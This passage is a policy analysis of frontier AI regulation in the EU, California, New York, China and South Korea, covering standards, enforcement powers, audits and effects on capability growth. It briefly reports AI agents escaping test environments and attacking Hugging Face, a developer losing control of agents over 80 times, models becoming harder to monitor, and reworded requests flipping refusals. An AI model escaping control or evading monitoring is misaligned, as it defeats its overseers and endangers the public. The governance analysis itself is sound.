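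The international standards organisations ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 later that year. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, and outside auditors can certify that the organisation meets them. The certificate covers the management system and does not show that any particular model is safe. Another standard, ISO/IEC 23894, gives guidance on managing AI risks. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, note that these documents and NIST's provide governance structures but typically do not prescribe a common set of measurements.

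OpenAI says in its framework that NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 inform its approach. A violation of such a general statement would be hard to prove, so SB 53 gives these standards little legal force.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write AI standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. The European Commission asked in 2023 for the standards to be ready by April 2025, but the committee missed the deadline. National delegations have to agree on technical requirements for a subject with few established methods. The delays contributed to the EU's decision to postpone its rules for high-risk systems. Most of this work concerns products such as hiring software, so the finished standards would not cover how to test a general-purpose model for help with weapons.

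A harmonised standard is a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or a similar body writes at the Commission's request and the EU then lists in its Official Journal. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", so anyone who claims the company is breaking the law must show why following the standard was not enough.

Under Article 55, a developer can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, but the Code does not give it the presumption of conformity that a standard would. The Code's advantage is speed. Independent experts led the drafting and finished it in about nine months, with comments from developers and civil society. They recommended that the Commission review it regularly, for example every two years, and allow emergency updates in exceptional cases.

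Smaller developers can also start from a template. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is in the public domain, draws mainly on the Code and leaves blanks for a company to fill in.

### China and South Korea

China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The framework lists risks from AI and suggests measures against them. Unlike China's security standard for generative AI, it specifically covers help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control. The framework is guidance, so a company faces no penalty for ignoring it. It may still matter because the same committee prepares the standards developers use when filing their services with the authorities, and could add these risks to those standards.

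South Korea put risk management into a statute, the AI Basic Act. Article 32 requires a company whose system exceeds the compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The company must also set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in health care or hiring, have separate duties that include human oversight. The Act requires much of the same work as the EU's Code, but does not itself set capability tiers or define an acceptable level of risk.

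### How good are the frameworks?

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. Hardly any company had stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate.

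The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares eight developers against the Code's requirements. It lists a published framework for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. In the institute's wider AI Safety Index of December 2025, which also covers subjects such as current harms, a panel of outside experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies grades in the D range.

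These grades partly reflect what the graders value. SaferAI favours numerical risk limits, so it marked down companies that had none. Both studies also came out before SB 53 took effect, and a good document does not prove that a company follows it. Even so, the low scores are a problem for California's approach, because SB 53 requires developers to keep their commitments but does not require those commitments to be adequate.

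### How much risk is acceptable?

The central objection to the laws themselves is also that they set no numerical limit on risk. Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that governments require developers to keep risk acceptable without defining that in measurable terms or specifying how to verify it. SB 53's figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion describe how severe an event must be, but not how likely. One developer could therefore accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an event while another insisted on one in a million.

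Levy and Perl compare this with aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours of operation. Engineers could not establish such a figure by testing alone. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, they would need n hours without a failure, where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p.

Showing through testing alone that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Aviation engineers instead analyse the design, trace each requirement through the software and calculate how parts could fail together. Nobody can yet do the same for the billions of weights in a language model.

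The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which criticises a proposed federal framework, points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating even chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. This supports the reply that the science cannot yet support a number.

Biological weapons show how quickly the uncertainty grows. Suppose that 100 people a year try to make one, and that a model raises each person's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The expected number of additional attacks is

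100 × (0.0001 − 0.00001) = 0.009 a year,

or about one every 110 years. With 10 people trying, it would be one every 1,100 years, and with 1,000 people, one every 11 years. An uplift study can help estimate how much the model improves someone's chances, but it cannot reveal how many people will try. A developer that wanted to meet a numerical limit could therefore do so by choosing convenient assumptions.

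Levy and Perl propose that a public authority decide what probability of failure is acceptable and in what conditions. A statistical method would then calculate an upper limit on the system's failure rate from tests on many slightly altered inputs, without access to the system's weights. They demonstrate the approach on an automatic braking system. In earlier work on small collision-avoidance networks, the method's estimates were within 1% of the exact answer, which researchers could calculate in those cases.

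The method suits a car's camera better than a chatbot used by a would-be terrorist, because it measures failures from random variation in the inputs. Levy and Perl explicitly exclude deliberate attacks, but someone seeking a weapon would keep rewording a request to find a version that works. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes in wording caused leading models to switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time.

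Their division of the problem is still useful. How much danger the public should bear is a political question, but the companies that profit from the models currently decide it. A government could set a limit now and require developers to publish their risk estimates with ranges and assumptions. The early estimates would be poor, but outsiders could see which assumptions mattered and challenge them.

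A limit would also have to specify whether it covers overall risk, marginal risk or both. Marginal risk is what one company's models add to the risk that already exists. Anthropic's new reports assess both. If regulators limited only marginal risk, five companies could each add an amount that seemed acceptable even though the total was too high.

Legislators can also set a standard without a number. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Courts already judge what is reasonable in negligence cases, where they weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of preventing it. This standard would have given the state grounds to object to a developer's threshold, which SB 53 does not. But developers might not have learned where the limit was until a court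 ruled on a model they had already released.

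## Who can inspect, fine or stop a developer

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect a general-purpose model, fine its developer and order the model off the EU market. No American authority has a comparable set of powers written for frontier models. California's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking SB 53, and federal officials usually test models only with the developer's consent.

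### The Commission's powers step by step

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains how the office's powers under the AI Act escalate. Under Article 91, the AI Office can demand technical documents, summaries of training data and other evidence that a developer is complying. If this evidence is not enough, or if the EU's scientific panel raises an alert about a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the office test the model itself. It can appoint outside experts and require access to the model through an API or to its source code.

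Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, the Commission can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can also offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk. The Commission can make these legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies only to companies with a turnover above €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. WSGR Data Advisor says a developer can also be fined for failing to answer a request accurately or for refusing access to a model.

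The Commission imposes these fines itself, whereas national regulators enforce the GDPR. This avoids disputes over which country's regulator has authority. Such a dispute ended Italy's privacy case against OpenAI, which the company won because the wrong country's regulator had fined it.

The Commission's powers have gaps. It cannot yet enforce the duties for models released before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, because their developers have until August 2027 to comply. Recalling a model would achieve little once people had downloaded its weights. If a developer uses a model only inside its American offices, there may be nothing on the EU market to withdraw.

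### From dialogue to a formal case

In its published answers about the AI Office's new powers, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases that dialogue does not resolve. Engineers may speak more freely in these meetings than when their lawyers are preparing a defence, and a developer can fix a problem in weeks instead of litigating for years. But outsiders cannot see what the developer conceded. Christoph warns that if the dialogues produce only vague assurances, developers will conclude that the office is unwilling to confront them.

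The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its formal powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

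In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which recounts Euronews' reporting. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission then asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

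On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January (*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were still assessing the two companies' replies.

Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This would let the Commission avoid arguing about whether the companies had to report the break-ins. Article 55 partly supports this theory because it requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. But the companies could still rely on the Act's exemption for research and testing.

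Even if the Commission opens a case, a fine may take a long time. The nearest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. Within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that they still changed behaviour, because platforms that might have treated the law as a formality saw the Commission using it.

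### Does the AI Office have enough people?

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Its regulation and compliance team had 34 people and its AI safety team 38. The Commission has proposed 38 more for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the non-profit Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If everyone in the two teams worked on these models, and all the new posts went to them too, the total would be

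34 + 38 + 38 = 110,

or about two-thirds of Pour Demain's figure. Pour Demain campaigns for strict enforcement, so its estimate may be generous. But the two teams also have other work, and the Digital Omnibus, in the version Christoph describes, would make the office responsible for supervising many AI systems as well as the models inside them.

The shortage matters less if the office concentrates on a few companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that it should do this, starting with areas such as cyber risk, and not wait for a major incident. But testing a frontier model is specialised work, and Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to do it.

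The office also has to verify what developers report. In November, Pour Demain and other groups told EU leaders in a letter that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers themselves declare, and asked for the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Without that capacity, a developer could understate the computing power used in training and avoid the systemic-risk rules.

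The Commission also faces political pressure. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Most of the developers that the AI Office supervises are American, so its first large fine could start a trade dispute. Officials may prefer binding commitments to fines.

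### What SB 53 lets California do

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a court agreed with the Midas Project that OpenAI broke the law three times in 2026, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, just large enough to have all the law's duties, would pay at most 0.2% of that revenue per violation. The EU's maximum fine for a company of that size is more than ten times as much.

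| Power | European Commission | California under SB 53 | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes, with fines for failing to answer | Developers must publish or file set documents; the attorney general can subpoena others in an investigation | Mostly voluntary |
| Test a model | Yes | No | By agreement with the developer |
| Order safety changes | Yes | No | No general power |
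| Take a model off the market | Yes, in the EU | No | No general power, though it has used export controls |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | None specific to frontier models |

ARI, which favours stronger federal rules, points out that SB 53 contains no emergency powers. If a company discovered that a model already in use posed a catastrophic risk, the law would require the company to reduce that risk only if its own safety framework did.

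### How the audit duty disappeared

The attorney general also needs some way to find out about violations. Outside audits are the obvious method, and an earlier version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030. Legislators added that requirement in July 2025, a month after *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended independent verification.

By September it was gone. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists its removal among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The same list includes:

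- a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- a rise in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million
- the loss of whistleblower protection for contractors
- a narrower definition of some reportable incidents, limited to those that cause actual harm.

*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. The last change in the list helps explain why California later concluded that the attack on Hugging Face did not have to be reported.

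Developers now only have to publish the extent to which they used outside evaluators, so a company that used none can comply by saying so. New York also dropped an outside-review requirement from its RAISE Act after fierce opposition, according to CSIS. Illinois kept its audit requirement, but audits do not begin until January 2028, so no state requires one yet. In Europe, the Code of Practice requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find suitable evaluators.

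The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code, argues that companies should not "grade their own homework". Developers have some reasonable objections to outside audits. There are few competent auditors and no settled methods for testing some of the most serious risks, and every outsider with deep access to a model is another security risk. Another difficulty, familiar from finance, is that a company may choose an auditor who is unlikely to cause trouble.

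An auditor can fairly easily establish, without new science, whether a company ran the tests its framework promised. Judging whether those tests were good enough is much harder. Compliance audits would therefore strengthen SB 53, but each company would still choose its own standard.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues likewise see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, but argue that California needs a stronger evaluation system. The two positions are compatible, but later laws will have a poor basis if nobody checks the evidence.

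### Government testing by agreement

Governments already test some frontier models without the power to require testing. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. The UK's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation.

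Under the White House's voluntary order of June 2026, companies that take part give the government access to their models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had earlier described a stricter version under which companies would release powerful models only "after they've been proven safe".

Government testers, unlike private auditors, may know from classified intelligence which attacks a hostile state is planning, and can test whether a model would help. The developer also gets a free expert check. But it can decline to take part, limit what the testers see, or release the model despite a bad result. CSIS's June list of companies with agreements does not include Meta.

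After June's export-control order against Anthropic, American developers cannot in practice treat the government's requests as entirely optional. But no statute specifies what officials may ask for or how developers can appeal.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws that don't mention AI, both older and much broader than SB 53, which he did not use.

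The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments with constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

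The other, more ambitious claim is public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights shared by a whole community. Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet. OpenAI can reply that the attack reached only five customer datasets at Hugging Face, and that a risk to everybody is not the same as an injury to the community. Bonta anticipates this reply in the complaint by describing other attacks, including one on a foreign government's health database.

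Bonta is seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. The total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control, the penalties would be

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000.

If it instead counted every Californian who relied on a misleading statement, the total could reach billions of dollars. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and he wants a court order changing how the company works. The order could matter most, because it might impose safety requirements that SB 53 does not contain.

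An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone (2026) that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem that every major developer has found (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. A claim of deception depends on what OpenAI promised, so the fact that other developers have the same problem is a weak defence. It is a better argument for dealing with the problem through a general rule.

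General laws have no compute threshold, no minimum number of casualties and no exemption for research, so Bonta can use them to avoid most of the definitions that kept the attack outside SB 53. But they usually apply after something has gone wrong. A judge without technical staff must then decide what counts as safe testing, perhaps years after the models have become obsolete.

The case also shows how little a regulator can learn from an unwilling company. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, but complains that it sent mostly public information, blog posts and redacted correspondence. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The European Commission could fine a developer for an incomplete answer, whereas Bonta has to ask a court to enforce a subpoena.

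### AB 1 would put evaluators inside companies

On 7 December 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan responded to these gaps by introducing AB 1, which would place state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers. This would address one weakness of ordinary audits, in which the company picks its own examiner. Evaluators who are there every day might also notice problems that a yearly visit would miss, though they could become too close to the people they check.

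The bill would require developers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before releasing them. Developers would have 24 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical safety incident, and one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The bill would also strengthen whistleblower protections.

AB 1's most forceful provision would let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that these orders could suspend a model's training, use or release. They would go beyond the EU's powers to withdraw a model from the market, because California could stop a model before anyone outside the company had used it. The office would need specialists to judge when an order was justified. A mistaken order could cut off hospitals and businesses that depend on the model.

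Bonta is sponsoring AB 1. Mowshowitz strongly supports it and lists some OpenAI employees among its other supporters, though their support doesn't commit the company. SB 53 lost its audit requirement and most of its maximum penalty between July and September 2025, so AB 1 may also change a lot before legislators pass it.

### Should federal law override the states?

Congress could make AB 1 ineffective even if California passes it, because federal law can displace state law (pre-emption). The Trump administration has sought pre-emption since 2025. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws that year but dropped it. In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended limiting federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules.

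Besides its litigation task force, the executive order of December 2025 outlined possible funding restrictions. A president cannot repeal a state statute by order, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a law is invalid. Otherwise the administration needs Congress. In March 2026 the administration recommended a light national law that would override existing and future state laws it considers cumbersome. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would override only state laws on the development of AI models, for three years, but nobody has formally introduced it.

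The main argument for one national rule is that developers sell the same model in every state. Fifty different rules would mean fifty sets of reports and deadlines, and the strictest large state would in effect decide for the others, whose voters had no say. National security is also a federal responsibility, and federal agencies have intelligence and technical staff that states lack. California accepts part of this argument, since its SB 53 prevents cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier developers.

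So far, state laws on frontier models differ little. California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions and thresholds, and a company that meets the strictest requirement on each point can largely satisfy all three. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws applies more to AI law as a whole, because states have introduced hundreds of bills on other subjects.

Supporters of state laws argue that the states are running useful experiments. The failure of the most demanding state bills already gives Congress some idea of what is workable. Ziosi and colleagues expect California's experience to inform federal policy. From 2028, audits in Illinois should show whether there are enough competent auditors and whether they find anything companies had missed. Congress would learn more from this than from more abstract debate about audits, although it won't be a clean experiment because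 the same developers operate in all three states.

The case for overriding state laws depends heavily on what would replace them. ARI objects to SB 53 as a national standard because it lacks verification, minimum standards and emergency powers. Newsweek notes that the Great American AI Act could conflict with some of the testing and control requirements in California's new bills. If AB 1 passes, state laws will differ more, which will strengthen the administration's argument for a single rule.

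Congress could instead set a national minimum and let states go further, as it has done for the privacy of medical records. Every developer would then face some enforceable duties, and California could keep its evaluators and emergency orders. But companies would still face different state rules, and avoiding those is their main reason for wanting a federal law.

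## Whether the rules in force affect capability growth

Regulators have fined AI developers, held up product launches and demanded documents, but no regulator is publicly known to have stopped a developer from training a model because it would be too capable. Their rules could still affect capability growth by making data, staff time or releases more expensive. When people say that rules shape the trajectory of AI, they may mean any of three things:

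- the rate of growth, or how fast the most capable models improve
- the direction of growth, or which abilities and safeguards developers build
- access, or who can use the models and when

A rule can change access without changing the rate. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. Suppose every new model reached Europe three months after the United States. The longest tasks Europeans could give a model would then be only

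2^(−3/3.6) ≈ 56%

as long as those Americans could, but the models would be improving as fast as before.

Even a rule that delays development may not slow capability growth for long. If it delays developers once by two months, every later model arrives two months late, but growth continues at the same pace. Growth slows permanently only if the rule adds time to the development of every new model.

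### The argument that rules slow growth

The argument has four premises:

1. The rule applies to the developers whose work drives capability growth.
2. It restricts something that growth depends on, such as data, computing power or researchers' time.
3. The cost is large compared with the gains developers make anyway.
4. Developers cannot avoid the cost by moving the work or doing it differently.

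A rule that fails on one of these points can still change the direction of growth or who has access to the results.

### Which developers the rules reach

The rules cover nearly all the important developers. The EU's privacy and AI laws apply to the leading American developers because they all sell in Europe, and SB 53 applies to the largest of them. DeepSeek denied that EU privacy law applied to it, but Italy's regulator disagreed.

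The first premise is true of these companies but only partly true of their work, because the rules don't cover all of it. SB 53's duties on frontier models don't apply to most of the Claude models released in 2026, since Anthropic trained them with fewer than 10^26 operations. The AI Act exempts much of the research and testing that developers do before release, when they make most of their capability gains.

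### What growth depends on

To build more capable models, developers need data, chips, researchers and, increasingly, AI systems that do research. None of the EU and US state laws limits how many chips a developer uses, because their compute thresholds only determine which duties apply. Privacy law limits the data they can use. For example, X agreed to stop training Grok on some Europeans' public posts after Ireland's privacy regulator went to court in 2024.

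But the abilities that are growing fastest seem to need personal data least. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports acceleration on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in these fields, so developers can improve a model by reinforcement learning on problems with known solutions, without collecting more personal data. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check. Privacy law could matter more there, because a chatbot that comforts people after a divorce, for example, probably benefits from training on real conversations.

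AI's contribution to research has become one of the most important inputs to capability growth. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and interviews with staff. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The rules barely affect this input. SB 53 requires reports on the risks of using models internally, but it does not limit that use.

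Italy's month-long ban on ChatGPT in 2023 gives some idea of how restricting access to AI might affect productivity. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares open-source programmers in Italy with similar programmers elsewhere, and finds that the Italians' productivity fell by 6.4% during the ban and recovered afterwards. The ban restricted access in Italy, but OpenAI's own researchers in California could still use ChatGPT. ChatGPT could then do far less of a programmer's work than current models can, so a similar interruption inside an AI company would probably reduce productivity much more now.

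### How large the cost is

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence on how privacy law changes firms' use of data. It uses a large cloud-computing provider's records from 2015 to 2021 to compare EU firms with similar US firms in the same industries. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms were storing about 26% less data than the US firms and doing 15% less computing. Computing fell too because a firm with less data has less to process and cannot easily replace the missing data with more processing power.

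Demirer and colleagues estimate from these choices that the GDPR raised the cost of using data by about 22%. Total production costs rose much less, by 0.6% for software firms and 0.1% for manufacturers, because data is a small part of firms' costs. The increase still totals about €18 billion a year across all the EU firms in the industries they studied.

The study excludes multinationals, so it does not cover the companies that build frontier models, but it helps with the scale of the problem. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, better methods soon offset a higher cost. When a rule raises the cost of reaching a given capability by a fraction c, the time this takes is

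t = ln(1 + c) / ln 6 years.

A 0.6% rise in cost delays a developer by little more than a day, a 22% rise by about six weeks, and a doubling by less than five months. Each delay happens only once. The formula assumes that a developer can make up for the rule's effect by spending more, which would not be true of a ban on training.

Lost time could matter more than lost money. Suppose that testing and paperwork add four weeks to each release, and that a developer otherwise produces a new generation of models every 26 weeks. If some of its researchers start on the next generation while others finish the tests, the rate does not change. If everyone has to wait, each generation takes 30 weeks, and the doubling time lengthens to

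3.6 × 30/26 ≈ 4.2 months.

California and the EU require the paperwork only at release or shortly afterwards, so researchers don't have to wait for it. A developer that has signed the Code of Practice would have to stop if it judged a risk unacceptable, but it decides for itself what level of risk is unacceptable. The third premise therefore looks false for the largest developers under the rules in force, though it may be true for smaller firms.

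### Whether the work moves or changes form

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares venture deals in the EU and the United States from 2014 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect, US investors led about 21% fewer deals a month in EU companies, relative to deals in US companies. Deals led by EU investors fell by about 13%, but that drop was not statistically significant. New and data-related companies lost the most. US investors joined more deals alongside European investors, which offset part of the decline. An earlier paper by three of the same economists, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021), also found fewer and smaller European deals.

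These studies are better evidence of where companies grow than of how fast technology advances worldwide, because money that an American investor withheld from a start-up in Berlin may have gone to one in Boston.

The GDPR applies to any app that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the developer is, so app developers had less room to avoid the law, and many gave up. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47%. The number of new apps that quickly reached 100,000 installations fell nearly as much, so the missing apps were not all trivial.

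Janßen and colleagues had few unaffected apps for comparison, so some of the change may have had other causes. But they also surveyed 650 German app developers, and one in seven reported withdrawing an app because of the new requirements and costs. One in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The closest parallel in AI is the many small companies that build products on another company's model. Privacy law may reduce the number of those products available without slowing capability growth in the underlying models.

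Inventors can also keep working but change their methods. In *Data-Biased Innovation* (2024), Frey, Presidente and Andres sorted AI patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021 by how much data the technology needs. Inventors in general shifted towards data-intensive methods over the 2010s, but after the GDPR, applicants with more exposure to the EU market filed fewer patents on these methods and more on data-saving ones. This is the clearest evidence that any of the laws in force has changed the direction of AI research.

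Frey and colleagues also find that the GDPR appears to have reduced AI patenting in the EU overall. Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau similarly argue in *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (2025) that AI innovation fell in the countries the law affected. Patent counts are a rough guide, because minor and major improvements count equally and leading AI developers keep many of their best methods secret instead of patenting them. The patents that Frey and colleagues studied also predate ChatGPT. A change in the direction of innovation need not slow capability growth, because a developer that learns to get the same result from less data can use the method everywhere.

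The EU's rules apply to any developer that sells general-purpose models in Europe, so a developer gains little by moving its offices elsewhere. It can avoid the rules by launching late in Europe or not at all.

### Late launches in Europe

Google released its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, about two months after opening it to some 180 other countries and territories. Ireland's privacy regulator had complained that Google had not given it enough information about the launch. Google added some safeguards during the delay by improving its notices and user controls.

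In 2024 Meta refused to give companies and individuals based in the EU a license for the Llama 3.2 models that can interpret images, after complaining that European regulation was unpredictable. Apple kept its Apple Intelligence features off European iPhones until the spring of 2025, several months after their American release. But Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires it to open its systems to rivals, so this delay is not evidence against privacy or AI rules.

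In all three cases the company had already built the product and people elsewhere were using it. Europeans lost access for a time, but the delays are not evidence that capability growth slowed. The companies' explanations may also be unreliable, because a company that blames a law for a delay may be lobbying to change it. Meta's postponed training on Europeans' posts is more likely to have affected capability, though it involved only one source of data.

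### Release dates, testing and spending

OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote new frameworks to comply with risk and security rules, and signatories of the EU's Code have to report their test results to the AI Office. The rules may have redirected some work by making companies test for dangers, such as manipulation, that they would otherwise have neglected. But leading developers had published safety frameworks and tested for several of the same dangers before any law required it, so it is hard to tell how much difference the rules made.

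There is little sign that the rules have changed release dates. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without the risk tiers that the Midas Project says California law required. No leading developer is publicly known to have postponed a model or shrunk a training run because of California's SB 53 or the EU AI Act's systemic-risk duties.

The US government's access directive of June 2026 had a much more visible effect, taking two Anthropic models offline for less than three weeks. It mainly affected access, but it may also have briefly slowed Anthropic's research because it covered the company's foreign employees.

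Outsiders also cannot tell whether the laws have led developers to move staff or computing power into safety work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power. These figures cover one company at one point in time, so they cannot show a shift. If every developer published such figures regularly, researchers could look for a shift when a new law took effect.

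### Why developers hold back models

The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says AI companies have internal models more powerful than the ones they sell. A company may keep a model internal because a law requires it, officials have asked it to, the company thinks the model is dangerous, or the model is unfinished or too expensive to run for customers.

Anthropic's own judgement best explains why it restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company cited the model's hacking ability. The White House's voluntary scheme did not yet exist, and SB 53, though in force, lets developers set their own conditions for release. The EU's Code is stricter, but it does not easily explain why Anthropic also restricted the model in the United States. Fear of lawsuits or future laws may also have played a part.

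Government pressure is a more likely cause in some later cases. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had approved, while Anthropic was still under the access directive. VandeHei's report that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models also suggests official influence, but through private reviews rather than the laws on frontier models. The government does not publicise these reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how many models they have delayed or for how long.

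A model withheld from release can still speed up capability growth. Its developer can use it to write code and run experiments, and can do more research with the computing power that customers would have used. Wildeford notes that companies run their AI systems with vastly more computing power than ordinary users can. A rule that only delays release could therefore widen the gap between what developers and the public can use, while leaving the rate of capability growth unchanged or even raising it.

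### What a doubling every 3.6 months can show

METR estimates that time horizons have kept growing very quickly while the rules have been in force. This doesn't show whether the rules have had an effect, because the estimate doesn't cover how fast models would have improved without them.

Anthropic's progress sped up after October 2025, just after California's governor signed SB 53 and two months after the EU's duties on general-purpose models began to apply. This timing does not show that the laws caused the acceleration. Nor does it rule out that they held progress back, because growth might have been faster still without them.

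Forecasts have not been accurate enough to show how fast capabilities would have grown without the rules. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, but METR found a speedup of about 2 times. An error that large could hide any plausible effect of a reporting duty.

Measurement error could hide a small effect too. Suppose that the rules make the doubling time 5% longer, so that it would be 3.42 months without them. Over a year, time horizons would then grow

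2^(12/3.42) ≈ 11.4 times instead of 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.1 times.

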